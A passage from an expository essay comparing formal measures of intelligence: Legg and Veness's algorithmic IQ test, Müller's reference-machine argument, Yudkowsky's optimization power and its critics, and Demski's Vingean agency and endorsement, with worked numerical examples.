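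Legg and Veness tested five learners besides the random agent. Freq ignores its observations and usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, but occasionally tries a random one. Three agents use versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by simulating possible futures. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order, from worst to best: random, Freq, the three Q-learners from the simplest to the most refined, and MC-AIXI. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI did relatively worse because it learned slowly, but the others kept their order.

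Legg and Veness then modified the language. They changed the number of symbols a cell can hold from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, used more cells for the observation, and wrote the observation before the reward. They report much the same results each time, except that learning was slower with more symbols or cells.

Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with new samples of programs and reported the differences in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016). In the standard version, the four simpler learners all scored within 1.4 points of their original results. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher in the shortest trials and 4.3 points lower in the longest, but Vadinský didn't know the settings that Legg and Veness had used for it.

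| Version of the language | Legg and Veness | Vadinský |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 5 symbols | Expected order in long trials | Same order by best score |
| 2, 10 or 20 symbols | Much the same results, slower learning | Order changes; more symbols mean lower scores, except for Freq |
| More observation cells | Much the same results, slower learning | Same order, except for MC-AIXI |

Vadinský had chosen the agents' settings for 5 symbols and suspects that they suited the other versions less well, so the changed order may have little to do with the language. Settings affect scores a great deal in this test. He tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI in the longest trials, and their average score was 47.5. In a statistical breakdown by setting, the worst group averaged 26.8 and the best 51.9, so testing only a bad configuration would badly underrate MC-AIXI.

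The number of symbols also determines how many actions the agent has. An agent with 20 actions faces different environments from one with two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reweighting the same environments. A cleaner experiment would keep the actions, observations and agents fixed and draw the programs from a very different language. Legg and Veness suggest trying the C-test's machine, which uses three registers instead of a tape.

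Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, judges the test reliable overall but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended it to two agents that learn with neural networks, VPG and PPO. Both started with lower scores than Q-learning, but with enough training their best scores were comparable to its own. PPO learned faster than VPG. The 2024 study used the 5-symbol BF machine again, so it doesn't show how the choice of machine affects the score.

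*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, also uses the mathematics of program length, testing frontier models on compression and prediction. It calls its metric "human-agnostic" because the metric doesn't rely on questions and answers centred on people. This addresses a different source of bias from the choice of reference machine, since a test without human questions may still have to measure program lengths on some machine.

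Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point, but they find it encouraging that BF was the first and only machine they tried. Their argument is fair, because if simple languages often produced absurd rankings, a first attempt would have had a good chance of producing one. But they judged the ranking sensible because it matched their own expectations about which agents were more intelligent, so someone without such expectations could not have used the result to check the machine.

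### Müller's random walk between machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tries to find the natural machines by mathematics alone. He starts with a string of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the probability that a random program prints this string is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then describes a bad machine that prints the string when given the program "0" and behaves like the ordinary machine after a "1", so the probability rises to more than 1/2.

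The bad machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one, because it has to be given the whole string. Müller suggested that unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general. He imagined feeding random bits to a machine, so that it starts to imitate another machine, which may in turn imitate a third, and so on. If the share of time this random walk spent on each machine converged, that share would measure how natural the machine is. Averaging complexity over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a measure that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

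Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle into stable long-run shares. There is an endless chain of machines, each more likely than the last to turn into its successor, so the walk can move along the chain and never return. He compares this to a computer virus, since each machine imitates many slightly altered copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable long-run shares, but the choice of set is also free.

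Müller's other argument is more general. Any machine can be relabelled by swapping some of its outputs, so that it prints one string whenever it would have printed another, and vice versa. If all machines are relabelled in the same way, they imitate one another exactly as the originals do, so the pattern of imitation can't favour a machine over its relabelled version. Müller expects this ambiguity to defeat any attempt to remove the dependence on a machine.

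The machines $U$ and $W$ in the earlier example differ in just this way, since the maze and the card game are swapped. If Müller is right, knowing which machines imitate which won't help us decide whether the maze or the card game should have the shorter program. A person might still have a good reason to care more about mazes, but that reason would have to come from outside the theory.

Averaging over all universal machines with some other set of weights doesn't solve the problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* shows that such an average belongs to the same class of priors as those from single machines, so it amounts to one more choice of machine.

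### What "natural" can mean

One could call a machine natural if it is small, like BF, which has eight instructions. This rules out a machine with a million coin tosses built in, but not every strange machine.

Another proposal is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter calculated what this would rule out. A machine with the dogmatic prior needs only $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, to run ordinary programs, which is 7 bits if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy. A length limit would therefore exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but perhaps not the dogma that one should do nothing, because that policy has a very short description. Leike and Hutter add that the proposal only moves the problem to the choice of the standard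 machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers agree on a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. They could still write programs in their favourite languages and count the interpreter as part of the length. The paper holds that the choice of machine then matters little, as long as the machine keeps certain constants in the paper's theorems small. That may be right for theorems about prediction, where a few bits make little difference, but a change of 3 bits reversed the order of agents A and B. Agreement on a machine also would not make the score a better guide to anything else.

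The most useful meaning of "natural" seems to be resemblance to the situations the tester cares about. Legg and Veness point out that a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog would favour those with logical rules. They also consider a more complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, or even a simulation in which each challenge is as probable as in real life. Such a machine would be much harder to build and would make the measure openly relative to our world. Hibbard would accept that relativity, since he thinks our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in the physical world.

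Once the tester has a purpose, it makes sense to ask which way an unsuitable machine pushes the score. Let $w(\mu)$ be the weights that suit the purpose and $w_U(\mu)$ the weights that the machine assigns, both scaled to add up to 1. The bias for agent $\pi$ is

$$b(\pi) = \sum_{\mu}\big(w_U(\mu) - w(\mu)\big)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

If a reference machine gives one environment more weight, it must give others less. Agents that do best in environments with too much weight therefore score too high, and agents that do best in those with too little score too low.

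Suppose a tester cares equally about the maze and the card game. Agents A and B should both score 0.55. Machine $U$ gives the maze eight times the weight of the card game, so A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.36. The bias is +0.27 for A and −0.19 for B. An agent that earned 0.55 in both environments would get the correct score on any machine.

Other reference machines bring agents' scores closer together. The scores are all equal on the machine with the randomly swapped buttons, and they are somewhat closer whenever a test contains many trivial environments. Almost 40% of the BF programs that Legg and Veness generated had 10 symbols or fewer, and they found the very shortest ones uninteresting. Vadinský found only limited differences among the agents and suspects that the test isn't complex enough. A small gap between two AIQ scores may therefore hide a larger difference in harder environments.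 A tester could check for this by reporting the rewards for short and long programs separately.

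## Yudkowsky's optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure needs only one result, a ranking of the alternatives, and a way to say how unlikely the result was, whereas universal intelligence needs a weight for every computable environment. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) starts from the idea that if we roughly know what a powerful agent wants, we expect the world to end up in a state that ranks high by its preferences. He then gives the agent a higher score the smaller the set of states that rank at least as high as the actual one.

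### Counting outcomes that are at least as good

With a finite number of outcomes, the simplest method is to count them. We count the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it reached, $x$, divide by the total, and take the negative logarithm to base two:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

An agent with eight possible outcomes scores 3 bits for the best, 2 bits for the second best, 1 bit for the fourth best and 0 bits for the worst. A result that only one random try in a million would match scores about 20 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because most optimized results are far less likely than one in a million. For example, shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

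Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what exactly counts as a random try. He later gave an example, which he credits to a reader, of an agent that has to print as small a number as possible. The agent prints 0, the obvious answer. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are $10^{10}$ possible numbers and the agent scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66 bits for the same answer.

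### From a count to a baseline

Yudkowsky had allowed for something better than a count. The score should reflect how improbable the result would be without any optimization, according to "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". The forum writer mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, builds this into the formula:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

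Here $P_0$ is the baseline distribution, the probabilities an observer gives to the outcomes if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. A score of two bits now means that an outcome at least this good had a 1/4 chance under the baseline. If an action can lead to several outcomes, its score is the average of their bits, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action.

The baseline prevents an agent from getting credit for avoiding outcomes that were never going to happen. A commenter on the post imagines a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. Simply counting outcomes would give a very high score to any agent that prefers the laws to hold. With a sensible baseline, the agent scores zero because the laws would have held without it.

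Yudkowsky also wanted the score to serve as evidence that an optimizer is present. A reader objected that the score reflects only how likely the result is without an optimizer, and ignores how likely it is with one. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see a result that scores 10. The chance of doing that well without an optimizer is only 1 in 1,024, yet the result is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done much better. The objection is correct, but it applies to detecting optimizers rather than to scoring a known one.

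### What more it takes to be intelligent

The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely things. Armstrong accepts that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, because the formula measures how powerful a system is in its actual position. Yudkowsky also distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition adds the requirements that a system optimize efficiently and across domains.

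To measure efficiency, Yudkowsky suggests dividing the bits by the resources used. Suppose two programs each find the best of a million options, which is worth about 20 bits. A program that tries all million gets 0.02 bits per thousand tries, while one that tries only a thousand gets 20. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed millions of real trials to produce its extremely improbable designs. He also requires breadth, but gives no formula for it. Deep Blue fails this requirement because it can optimize only chess positions.

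Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense, and preferred to ask how a system's output changes with each of its inputs. If one program uses more memory and another takes more time, dividing by resources requires somebody to decide how many gigabytes count as equal to an hour.

Resources also affect the undivided score. A critic in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* objected that exhaustive search would score highest. Armstrong replied that a machine due to be smashed in a year gets no credit for a search that would take longer. The critic pointed out that a ten-minute search and a ten-year search would then get different scores. Armstrong accepted this, as long as the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

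### Solutions that look obvious

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes a definition by the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum. They call a system intelligent if it quickly finds a good enough answer in a range of possibilities that looks immense "a priori (to observers)", and how immense the range looks depends on the observer.

Yudkowsky described this effect himself. A person who sees an answer without effort tends to treat it as likely from the start, although a chimpanzee might never find it. Suppose that one random answer in a million solves a puzzle, but a clever observer would have given the solution a probability of 1/2. A machine that solves the puzzle scores 20 bits against the random baseline but only 1 bit against the observer's expectations. Another machine, whose answer is slightly worse than the obvious one but still better than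 nearly all random answers, scores close to 0 against those expectations. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. Deep Blue's programmers might likewise count writing the program as one achievement, while the program has to optimize every game separately.

He therefore separates optimization power from how impressive a solution seems to people. A commenter on Armstrong's post compares subtraction with the problem of finding yes-or-no settings that make a logical formula true. If each problem has one right answer among $2^{20}$ candidates, solving either is worth 20 bits. But a pocket calculator can subtract, while no known method solves the logical problem quickly in every case. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying that he was not trying to measure effort, because what is easy for one mind may be too hard for another. His position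 is consistent, but it has the awkward consequence that we can infer little from a score of 20 bits about how sophisticated the solver is.

### The room-tidying robot

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant works through a case with only two outcomes. He has built a robot to tidy a room, and he is extremely confident that the room would stay untidy without it. He puts the chance of a tidy room at 1/2048. The robot tidies the room, so its score is

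$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2048} = 11 \text{ bits}$$

The baseline describes the room without the robot, so the robot's builder can be certain that it will succeed and still give it 11 bits. If he became even surer that the room would otherwise stay untidy, the score would go up.

Now suppose he is wrong about the room. Unknown to him, a cleaner comes on one day in four, so the true chance of a tidy room without the robot is 1/4. The robot deserves 2 bits, and he has overstated its power by 9. In general, the bias is the difference between the two scores:

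$$b = -\log_2 p_{\text{believed}} + \log_2 p_{\text{true}} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{believed}}}$$

| Believed chance of a tidy room | Score | Bias if the true chance is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2048 | 11 bits | +9 bits |
| 1/64 | 6 bits | +4 bits |
| 1/4 | 2 bits | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| 1 | 0 bits | −2 bits |

An observer who overlooks other causes of the result gives the agent too much credit, and one who wrongly expects a cleaner to come gives it too little. Because a score can't fall below 0, nobody can underrate this robot by more than 2 bits, but an observer can overrate it by any amount. If he were certain that the room would stay untidy, the score would be infinite.

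Watching the robot for longer does not reveal the builder's mistake. If the cleaner's visits are independent from day to day, ten tidy days are worth 20 bits, but the builder awards 110. He would have to watch the room without the robot to discover it.

His scores can still support some comparisons. Suppose the room can also end up half tidy. Every outcome at least as good as a tidy room is also at least as good as a half-tidy one, so no baseline, however wrong, can give the half-tidy result more bits than the tidy one. If two robots each produce one definite result in the same room, his scores will therefore never rank them in the wrong order, though the robots may tie.

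This protection disappears when we average over several results. Robot A always leaves the room half tidy, while robot B leaves it tidy half the time and untidy the other half. If the baseline chance is 1/4 for a room that is at least half tidy and 1/8 for a tidy one, A scores 2 bits and B averages 1.5. An observer who instead puts the chance of a tidy room at 1/64 gives B an average of 3 bits and ranks it above A. Comparisons between rooms are also unreliable, because a robot in the room with the unnoticed cleaner can easily outscore a better robot in another room.

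### Does full knowledge abolish optimizers?

Garrett Baker, another participant in the discussion, finds it strange to measure optimization by an observer's probabilities. To him, this suggests that the more we know about how an agent works, the less its results are optimized. Someone who wrote an optimization algorithm and knows what result it will reach would have to say that it no longer optimizes.

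The chess programmer who gave her own program 0 bits was in that position. But the reply to Baker is that Yudkowsky's measure uses how surprised the observer would be by the result if no optimizer were present, rather than what the observer actually expects. Knowing about the robot removes the observer's actual surprise but doesn't change this hypothetical surprise.

Baker objected that if we knew everything, nothing would ever be an optimizer. He compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis that there is an atom predicts the world, which seems a poor way to begin a theory of atoms. The defender answered that Yudkowsky offers a measure and not a definition, just as length measures how much of a thing there is without defining what the thing is. On this view, optimization itself is a system's state moving up an ordering. Another participant replied that length is a feature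 of the world, whereas optimization power seems to be a feature of somebody's map of it. If we had all the information, we would know that the robot cleans the room, and there would be no other possibility to compare this with.

The participant who described the robot answered that extra information can move the actual world further from the baseline as well as closer to it, so the score doesn't have to be 0. He seems to be right about information about the robot. But an observer who knew exactly what would happen in the empty room would put the chance of it being tidy at either 0 or 1. The robot could still make a difference, but its score would be either infinitely many bits or none, with no values in between.

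He also suggested running experiments instead of imagining worlds. We could record what happens in a messy room with the robot in it, then set the room up the same way and record what happens without the robot. The observer would then be an instrument that can be checked. If 5 of 20 rooms without the robot ended up tidy, we would estimate the baseline at 1/4 and the score at 2 bits, and the builder would find out about the cleaner.

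High scores would take many trials to confirm. If none of the 20 rooms became tidy, we could be 95% confident only that the chance was below about 14%, and so that the robot's score was at least 2.8 bits. Confirming 11 bits with the same confidence would take more than 6,000 rooms. The experimenter must also decide which details of the room's setup to keep the same. If every detail were identical, including the cleaner's plans for the day, all the rooms might turn out alike and the baseline would again be 0 or 1, so some details have to vary to give a figure in between.

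### Choosing the baseline

The participant who called the measure a feature of somebody's map also argued that choosing the baseline is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but if every possible state of the world counts equally, a taco has the same score in both places. We can fix this by assigning tacos a lower probability in the desert, but choosing that probability requires judging how hard the task is, which is what we wanted to measure. The participant still expects that there is a correct baseline, which depends partly on the world and partly on our map of it.

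Armstrong found a related difficulty, which is that the baseline describes worlds without the agent, while the result belongs to a world that contains it. To say that the agent reached one of the baseline outcomes, we have to treat two worlds as the same apart from the agent, although its presence may have changed much else. So we need a rule about which differences to ignore. This is easy for the robot, since "tidy" describes only the room, but it would be much harder for an agent that had transformed a whole economy. Demski also doubts that we could remove an agent from our model without first having a way to detect agents.

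The participant who imagined the broken laws of physics takes a more relaxed view. He thinks every measure of this kind needs a baseline, so the best we can do is state which one we are using. An objective choice may sometimes exist, for example if we know that all outcomes are equally possible. He thinks anyone who tries to manage without a baseline will end up using one anyway, while pretending that it is objective. The printer example supports this, because simple counting amounts to a baseline in which every number is equally likely.

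Alex Altair hopes to define optimization in a way that doesn't depend on an observer. He suggests that a system is being objectively optimized if the Kolmogorov complexity of its state is falling, meaning that the shortest program that describes the state is getting shorter. An ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about either. He says he is still working out the mathematics.

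The choice of reference machine would matter less here than it does for universal intelligence, because physical states usually take very long programs to describe. The larger worry is that the suggestion leaves out what the agent wants. A book containing only the letter A has much lower complexity than a Shakespeare play of the same length. Altair's test would count replacing the play with that book as optimization, but for someone who wants to read a good play it is the opposite.

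### Whose ranking?

If the measure keeps the agent's preference ranking of outcomes, the observer has to know that ranking and can get it wrong. Suppose a robot empties every drawer onto the floor to find a lost key, and finds it. An observer who thinks the robot was tidying gives it 0 bits. If the key had a 1/32 chance of turning up anyway, the correct score is 5 bits.

An observer who can choose any ranking can make anything look powerful. For example, an agent that wanted the exact sequence produced by thirty coin tosses would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that stating what the agent wants and how powerful it is shorten the total description of what we observe. Naming the sequence as a goal takes about 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so assuming an agent doesn't shorten the description. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify as an agent either,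 because "it always lands heads" is shorter than a description that includes a goal.

This rules out the most absurd rankings. But Yudkowsky calls it an epistemic criterion, and admits that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. So even whether to apply the measure depends on what the observer can predict by other means.

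Armstrong's other main criticism is that the score measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI whose plan is 10,000 bits harder to find than the human plan, but only slightly better, is "not one to fear". Yudkowsky gives an example of the opposite mismatch, though to make a different point. If a single switch determines whether the world is saved, and both settings were equally likely, saving the world scores only 1 bit. A commenter defends the measure by pointing out that some problems leave little to gain. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most 1%. This seems a fair defence of using the score to measure difficulty, but also a good reason not to use it to measure danger.

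A ranking also causes trouble when the result is uncertain. Armstrong takes eight equally likely outcomes and supposes that an agent has an even chance of reaching the best, which scores 3 bits, or the fourth best, which scores 1. The average is 2 bits, the same as for reaching the second best with certainty. If the best outcome became trillions of times more valuable, the gamble would be far better than the certain result, but both would still score 2 bits. Altair doesn't see this as a problem, because in his view optimization only means moving up an ordering, and an agent needs numerical values, or utilities, when it has to choose between gambles.

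Attempts to bring utilities back in have had their own problems. mattmacdermott considers asking what share of the baseline's expected utility, measured from the worst possible outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The resulting score depends on an outcome that should be irrelevant. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, the best scores 0.93 bits. Adding an outcome worth minus a million that has no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits. mattmacdermott claims that such an addition would push the score towards 0, but under the post's formula the score approaches the one that Yudkowsky's ranking gives.

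Measuring optimization over time requires another choice. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that we can't simply average ranks over a series of states, so we have to pick one, such as the worst or the median. Suppose higher ranks are better, and one robot leaves the room at rank 3 on each of three days while another leaves it at ranks 1, 4 and 4. The first robot does better if we compare their worst days, and the second does better if we compare their median days.

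Scores are even harder to compare when systems have different goals. Armstrong imagines two copies of the same system, one that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet and one that wants to do so while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The second would probably score lower because its goal is so hard to reach, though he thinks it is plausibly more dangerous. Another participant in the 2023 discussion considers two identical agents, one with an easy task and one with an impossible task, and concludes that a measure based on utilities should compare only agents with the same goal.

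## Demski's endorsement and Vingean agency

To calculate optimization power, the observer has to imagine what would have happened without the agent. A simpler measure uses only what the observer expects of the agent as it is. By this measure, an agent is intelligent to the extent that the observer can't predict it.

### Intelligence as unpredictability

*More on predicting agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests comparing the intelligence of two agents by asking whether one can predict the other. In its example, an agent acts on a polynomial whose highest power is $k$, and a predictor can use only polynomials with powers up to $j$. The predictor can in principle predict the agent perfectly if $j$ is greater than $k$, but will usually make mistakes if $j$ is smaller.

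Suppose the agent plays the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on. A predictor limited to straight lines predicts 7 after 1 and 4. A predictor that can also use squares can predict 9 from the first three numbers. The agent therefore seems clever to the first predictor and simple to the second, although it plays the same numbers against both.

A commenter objected that an agent could raise its measured intelligence by acting more randomly, even though this would make it worse at getting what it wants. In the extreme case, nothing would score higher than a true random number generator.

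In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard described a game in which an evader writes 0 or 1 each round while a predictor tries to guess which. Each knows the other's past choices. If both are ordinary programs and one has enough extra computing power to simulate every possible opponent, it will win every round from some point on. But Hibbard showed that a player that tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds, no matter how powerful its opponent is.

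The coin also never wins more than half, whether it is evading or predicting. *More on predicting agents* says that an agent can gain a decisive advantage by predicting its opponent while remaining unpredictable. A coin can't do that, so the objection refutes unpredictability as a measure but not the two-way comparison.

The two-way comparison also has problems, because people often become more predictable as they learn. Another commenter points out that a small child asked for 2 + 2 might say "green", while an adult who has learned the right answer is easy to predict. Predicting someone also doesn't require being as intelligent as they are. One person may favour teamwork and another independence, and each may know exactly what the other will do but consider it a mistake, rightly or wrongly.

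### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's example of a drive to the airport suggests that the missing element is confidence about the outcome. He can't predict any of his friend's turns but is confident that they will arrive in time. With ten junctions and three choices at each, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of turns. If the friend chose each turn at random, Yudkowsky would be just as unsure about the turns but would expect to miss his flight.

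*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses its title to name the state of mind in which we are less sure of an agent's actions but surer of their outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could no longer foresee its exact moves once they had made it better at chess than any human, but they still knew that it would try to win. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares a champion with an opponent who chooses at random among moves that look reasonable to you. You may be equally unsure of either player's next move, but only the champion is nearly certain to beat you.

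In *Vingean Agency*, a post that preceded *Meaning and Agency*, Demski builds a notion of agency on this. The name comes from the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. In the clearest case, the observer believes that the agent knows everything he knows, and possibly more, and that its actions will be at least as effective as the best plan he can think of. The observer can then narrow down what the agent will do only by working out what is good or bad for its goals.

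The observer has little need for a separate list of the agent's beliefs, because he doesn't think the agent is mistaken about anything. If the agent wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left.

A random number generator doesn't qualify as an agent, since nobody expects its outputs to achieve anything. But predictable results and unpredictable steps are not enough to identify an agent. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* mentions that we can expect a mountain to wear down while knowing very little about rocks or the chemistry of erosion. In the commenter's view, a good abstraction lets us predict an outcome without working through the steps, whether or not any reasoning is involved.

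### Agency that disappears on inspection

Demski says that Vingean agency can vanish as the observer comes to understand the agent better. If the observer learns more about the world, or gets better at working out the consequences of what he already believes, he may come to predict the agent completely. Demski describes a spectrum from agents that know everything the observer knows to agents so simple that the observer can predict all their behaviour. Most agents fall in between, knowing some things the observer doesn't but not everything he does.

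Ants have very little Vingean agency for Demski because he understands how they find the food in his house. He can also take a more naive view, in which the ants simply find the food, and this usually saves him effort. He thinks agency in general might be Vingean agency from some perspective.

One commenter didn't see why the disappearance was a problem. The commenter argued that we can use the density of gases to predict that a helium balloon will rise, and that density isn't a suspect idea just because we could in theory add up the forces from every molecule instead. Demski replied that he worries about the standard theory of agency, which describes agents by probabilities and utilities. It is written from the perspective of someone who can already predict every choice an agent would make, so it may leave out something that only a less knowledgeable observer can see. He compared this to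 trying to understand entropy without any notion of uncertainty.

The observer's computing power matters as well as their knowledge. Another commenter points out that the same system can look like an agent to an observer with little computing power but not to one with plenty. Even someone who can see every part of a program may have to run it to find out what it will do. So Turing's man who has found out the rules might still be unable to predict what the machine will do next.

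### What it means to endorse a process

*Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) replaces unpredictability with endorsement as the relation between observer and agent. Demski defines endorsement of a process as "when you would take its conclusions for your own, if you knew them". He adds that "we perceive agency when something is better at doing something than us", because we then endorse some aspect of its reasoning or activity.

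The simplest case concerns beliefs. If $P_1$ stands for the observer's probabilities and $P_2$ for the agent's, the observer endorses the agent's belief about $X$ when

$$P_1\big(X \mid \text{“}P_2(X) = p\text{”}\big) = p$$

So if she supposes that the agent gives $X$ a probability of $p$, she gives $X$ that probability too. The quotation marks are a reminder that she has to interpret something in her world, such as a remark or a number on a screen, as the agent's belief.

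Demski gives the example of a coin toss that two people consider 50-50. One of them then looks at the coin. If he says he is 98% sure of heads, the other should become 98% sure too, because he knows more than she does, even if he isn't infallible. He has no reason to adopt her 50%. Demski thinks this asymmetry is important, since people who endorsed only opinions identical to their own could never improve.

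For actions, he uses a similar condition:

$$C_1^{U_2,P_1}\big(A \mid \text{“}C_2^{U_2,P_2}(A) = a\text{”}\big) = a$$

- $A$ is the set of options.
- $U_2$ is the goal that the observer attributes to the agent.
- $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the ways in which the observer and the agent choose, given a goal and some beliefs.

In words, if the observer had the agent's goal and learned that the agent had chosen $a$, she would choose $a$ too. A chess player can therefore endorse her opponent's moves as good ways of beating her. If the goal is the observer's own, Demski calls the endorsement "absolute". When the value of an action depends on the state of the wider world, as it does for a driver, Demski calls it "control endorsement".

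This condition is easier to meet than the one for Vingean agency. The programmer who ran her chess program this morning knows which move it will play, so for her it has no Vingean agency. But if she wants to win, she will still play the move it recommends. People who know exactly how a pocket calculator multiplies also still accept its answers.

The condition also admits some things that hardly anyone would call agents. For example, a lost walker who wants to reach lower ground does well to follow a stream, so he endorses the stream's direction if we treat it as a choice. The commenter who raised erosion makes the related point that Demski seems to start from a process that already has beliefs and takes actions, and then defines endorsement for it.

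### Honest beliefs instead of a baseline

Demski finds Yudkowsky's baseline "rather artificial", since to construct it the observer has to forget the agent's competence. A commenter replied that people do this all the time. Someone who admires a friend's competence can imagine what a typical person would have done in the same situation and consider the difference. And someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and finds a grid of houses is surprised for the reason the measure suggests. Demski agreed that such comparisons are often meaningful but doubted that anyone could give them a satisfying mathematical definition.

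The same commenter suggested comparing a system's path with the average over every path it could have taken, and thought Alex Flint's work on optimization pointed towards this approach. Demski thought Flint was instead looking for states that a whole system tends to move towards, but agreed that Flint did not need to remove the agent. The commenter pointed out that averaging over paths still requires weighting them, and argued that optimization only makes sense relative to some expectation.

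Demski says that endorsement is also relative to an expectation. He describes $P_1$ as a baseline distribution but thinks it can be "our honest beliefs". The observer then doesn't have to imagine a world without the agent, but the result depends on everything she believes about the agent. Demski mentions neither the Turing test nor Legg and Hutter's measure. Unlike a judge in the imitation game, who has to decide which witness is human, Demski's observer only has to decide whether to do what the agent does.

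### Two records of the same adviser

Suppose a farmer and a sailor sometimes ask the same adviser whether it will rain. Each also has a barometer that is right 70% of the time. The farmer has checked the adviser on 20 mornings and found him right on 18. The sailor has checked him on 20 other mornings and found him right on 13. To avoid reading too much into a short record, each adds one success and one failure before estimating the adviser's accuracy, $q$.

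One morning, the adviser says "rain" and both barometers say "dry". If rain is otherwise as likely as not, and the adviser and the barometers make their mistakes independently, the chance of rain is

$$\frac{0.3\,q}{0.3\,q + 0.7\,(1 - q)}$$

| | Record | Expected accuracy | Chance of rain | Follows the adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 18 of 20 | 86% | 73% | Yes |
| Sailor | 13 of 20 | 64% | 43% | No |

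The farmer endorses the adviser and the sailor doesn't, although the adviser told them both the same thing. Neither reasoned badly, but the sailor was unlucky. If the adviser's true accuracy is 80%, anyone who checked him on 20 mornings would have about a 9% chance of finding him right 13 times or fewer.

If they combined their records, they would have 31 out of 40 and would expect him to be right 76% of the time. Both would then follow him. Evidence can settle this sort of disagreement, unlike a disagreement over which reference machine to use, which would remain however much we learned about two agents.

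But suppose the sailor buys a barometer that is right 90% of the time. He should now ignore the adviser whenever the adviser contradicts the barometer, even if he and the farmer both know that the adviser is right 80% of the time. The farmer should still follow the adviser. Endorsement therefore depends on the observer's other evidence as well as the adviser's accuracy.

Endorsement also depends on the question. If it rains on only 60% of the mornings when the adviser says "90%", the sailor won't adopt that figure, but he may still agree that he should wear waterproofs. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* proposes a condition called Total Trust, which amounts to being willing to leave every decision to someone who certainly shares one's basic preferences. Total Trust seems closer to what people want from an adviser than adopting his exact numbers.

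### Can endorsement rank agents?

Endorsement is yes-or-no, so it doesn't capture degrees of optimization power, but Demski suggests a way to recover some of this information. Suppose an observer endorses both Bob and Carol. If she would still endorse Carol after learning what Bob decided, but would not still endorse Bob after learning what Carol decided, then she trusts Carol more. Demski hoped that such comparisons would put agents in at least a partial order, though he had not checked.

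A commenter found that they don't. Suppose the observer has to guess how a fair coin landed. Carol and Bob both look at the coin, but Carol gives the wrong answer 1 time in 100 and Bob 1 time in 4. Dave says "heads" if Carol has made a mistake and "tails" if she hasn't.

- Between Bob and Dave, the observer goes with Bob, because Dave's answer by itself contains no information about the coin.
- Between Carol and Bob, she goes with Carol. When they disagree, Carol is 33 times as likely to be the one who is right.
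- Between Carol and Dave, she should therefore go with Carol. But when Dave says "heads", she knows that Carol is wrong and does the opposite of what Carol said.

So Carol ranks above Bob and Bob above Dave, but the observer doesn't always follow Carol once she has heard Dave. Demski found the example very interesting and wondered whether another definition would avoid it. The commenter suspected such cases arise whenever one expert's answers can reveal something about another's. A simple ranking by accuracy works well enough for experts who make mistakes independently, as in the rain example.

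### Legitimacy and the successful tipster

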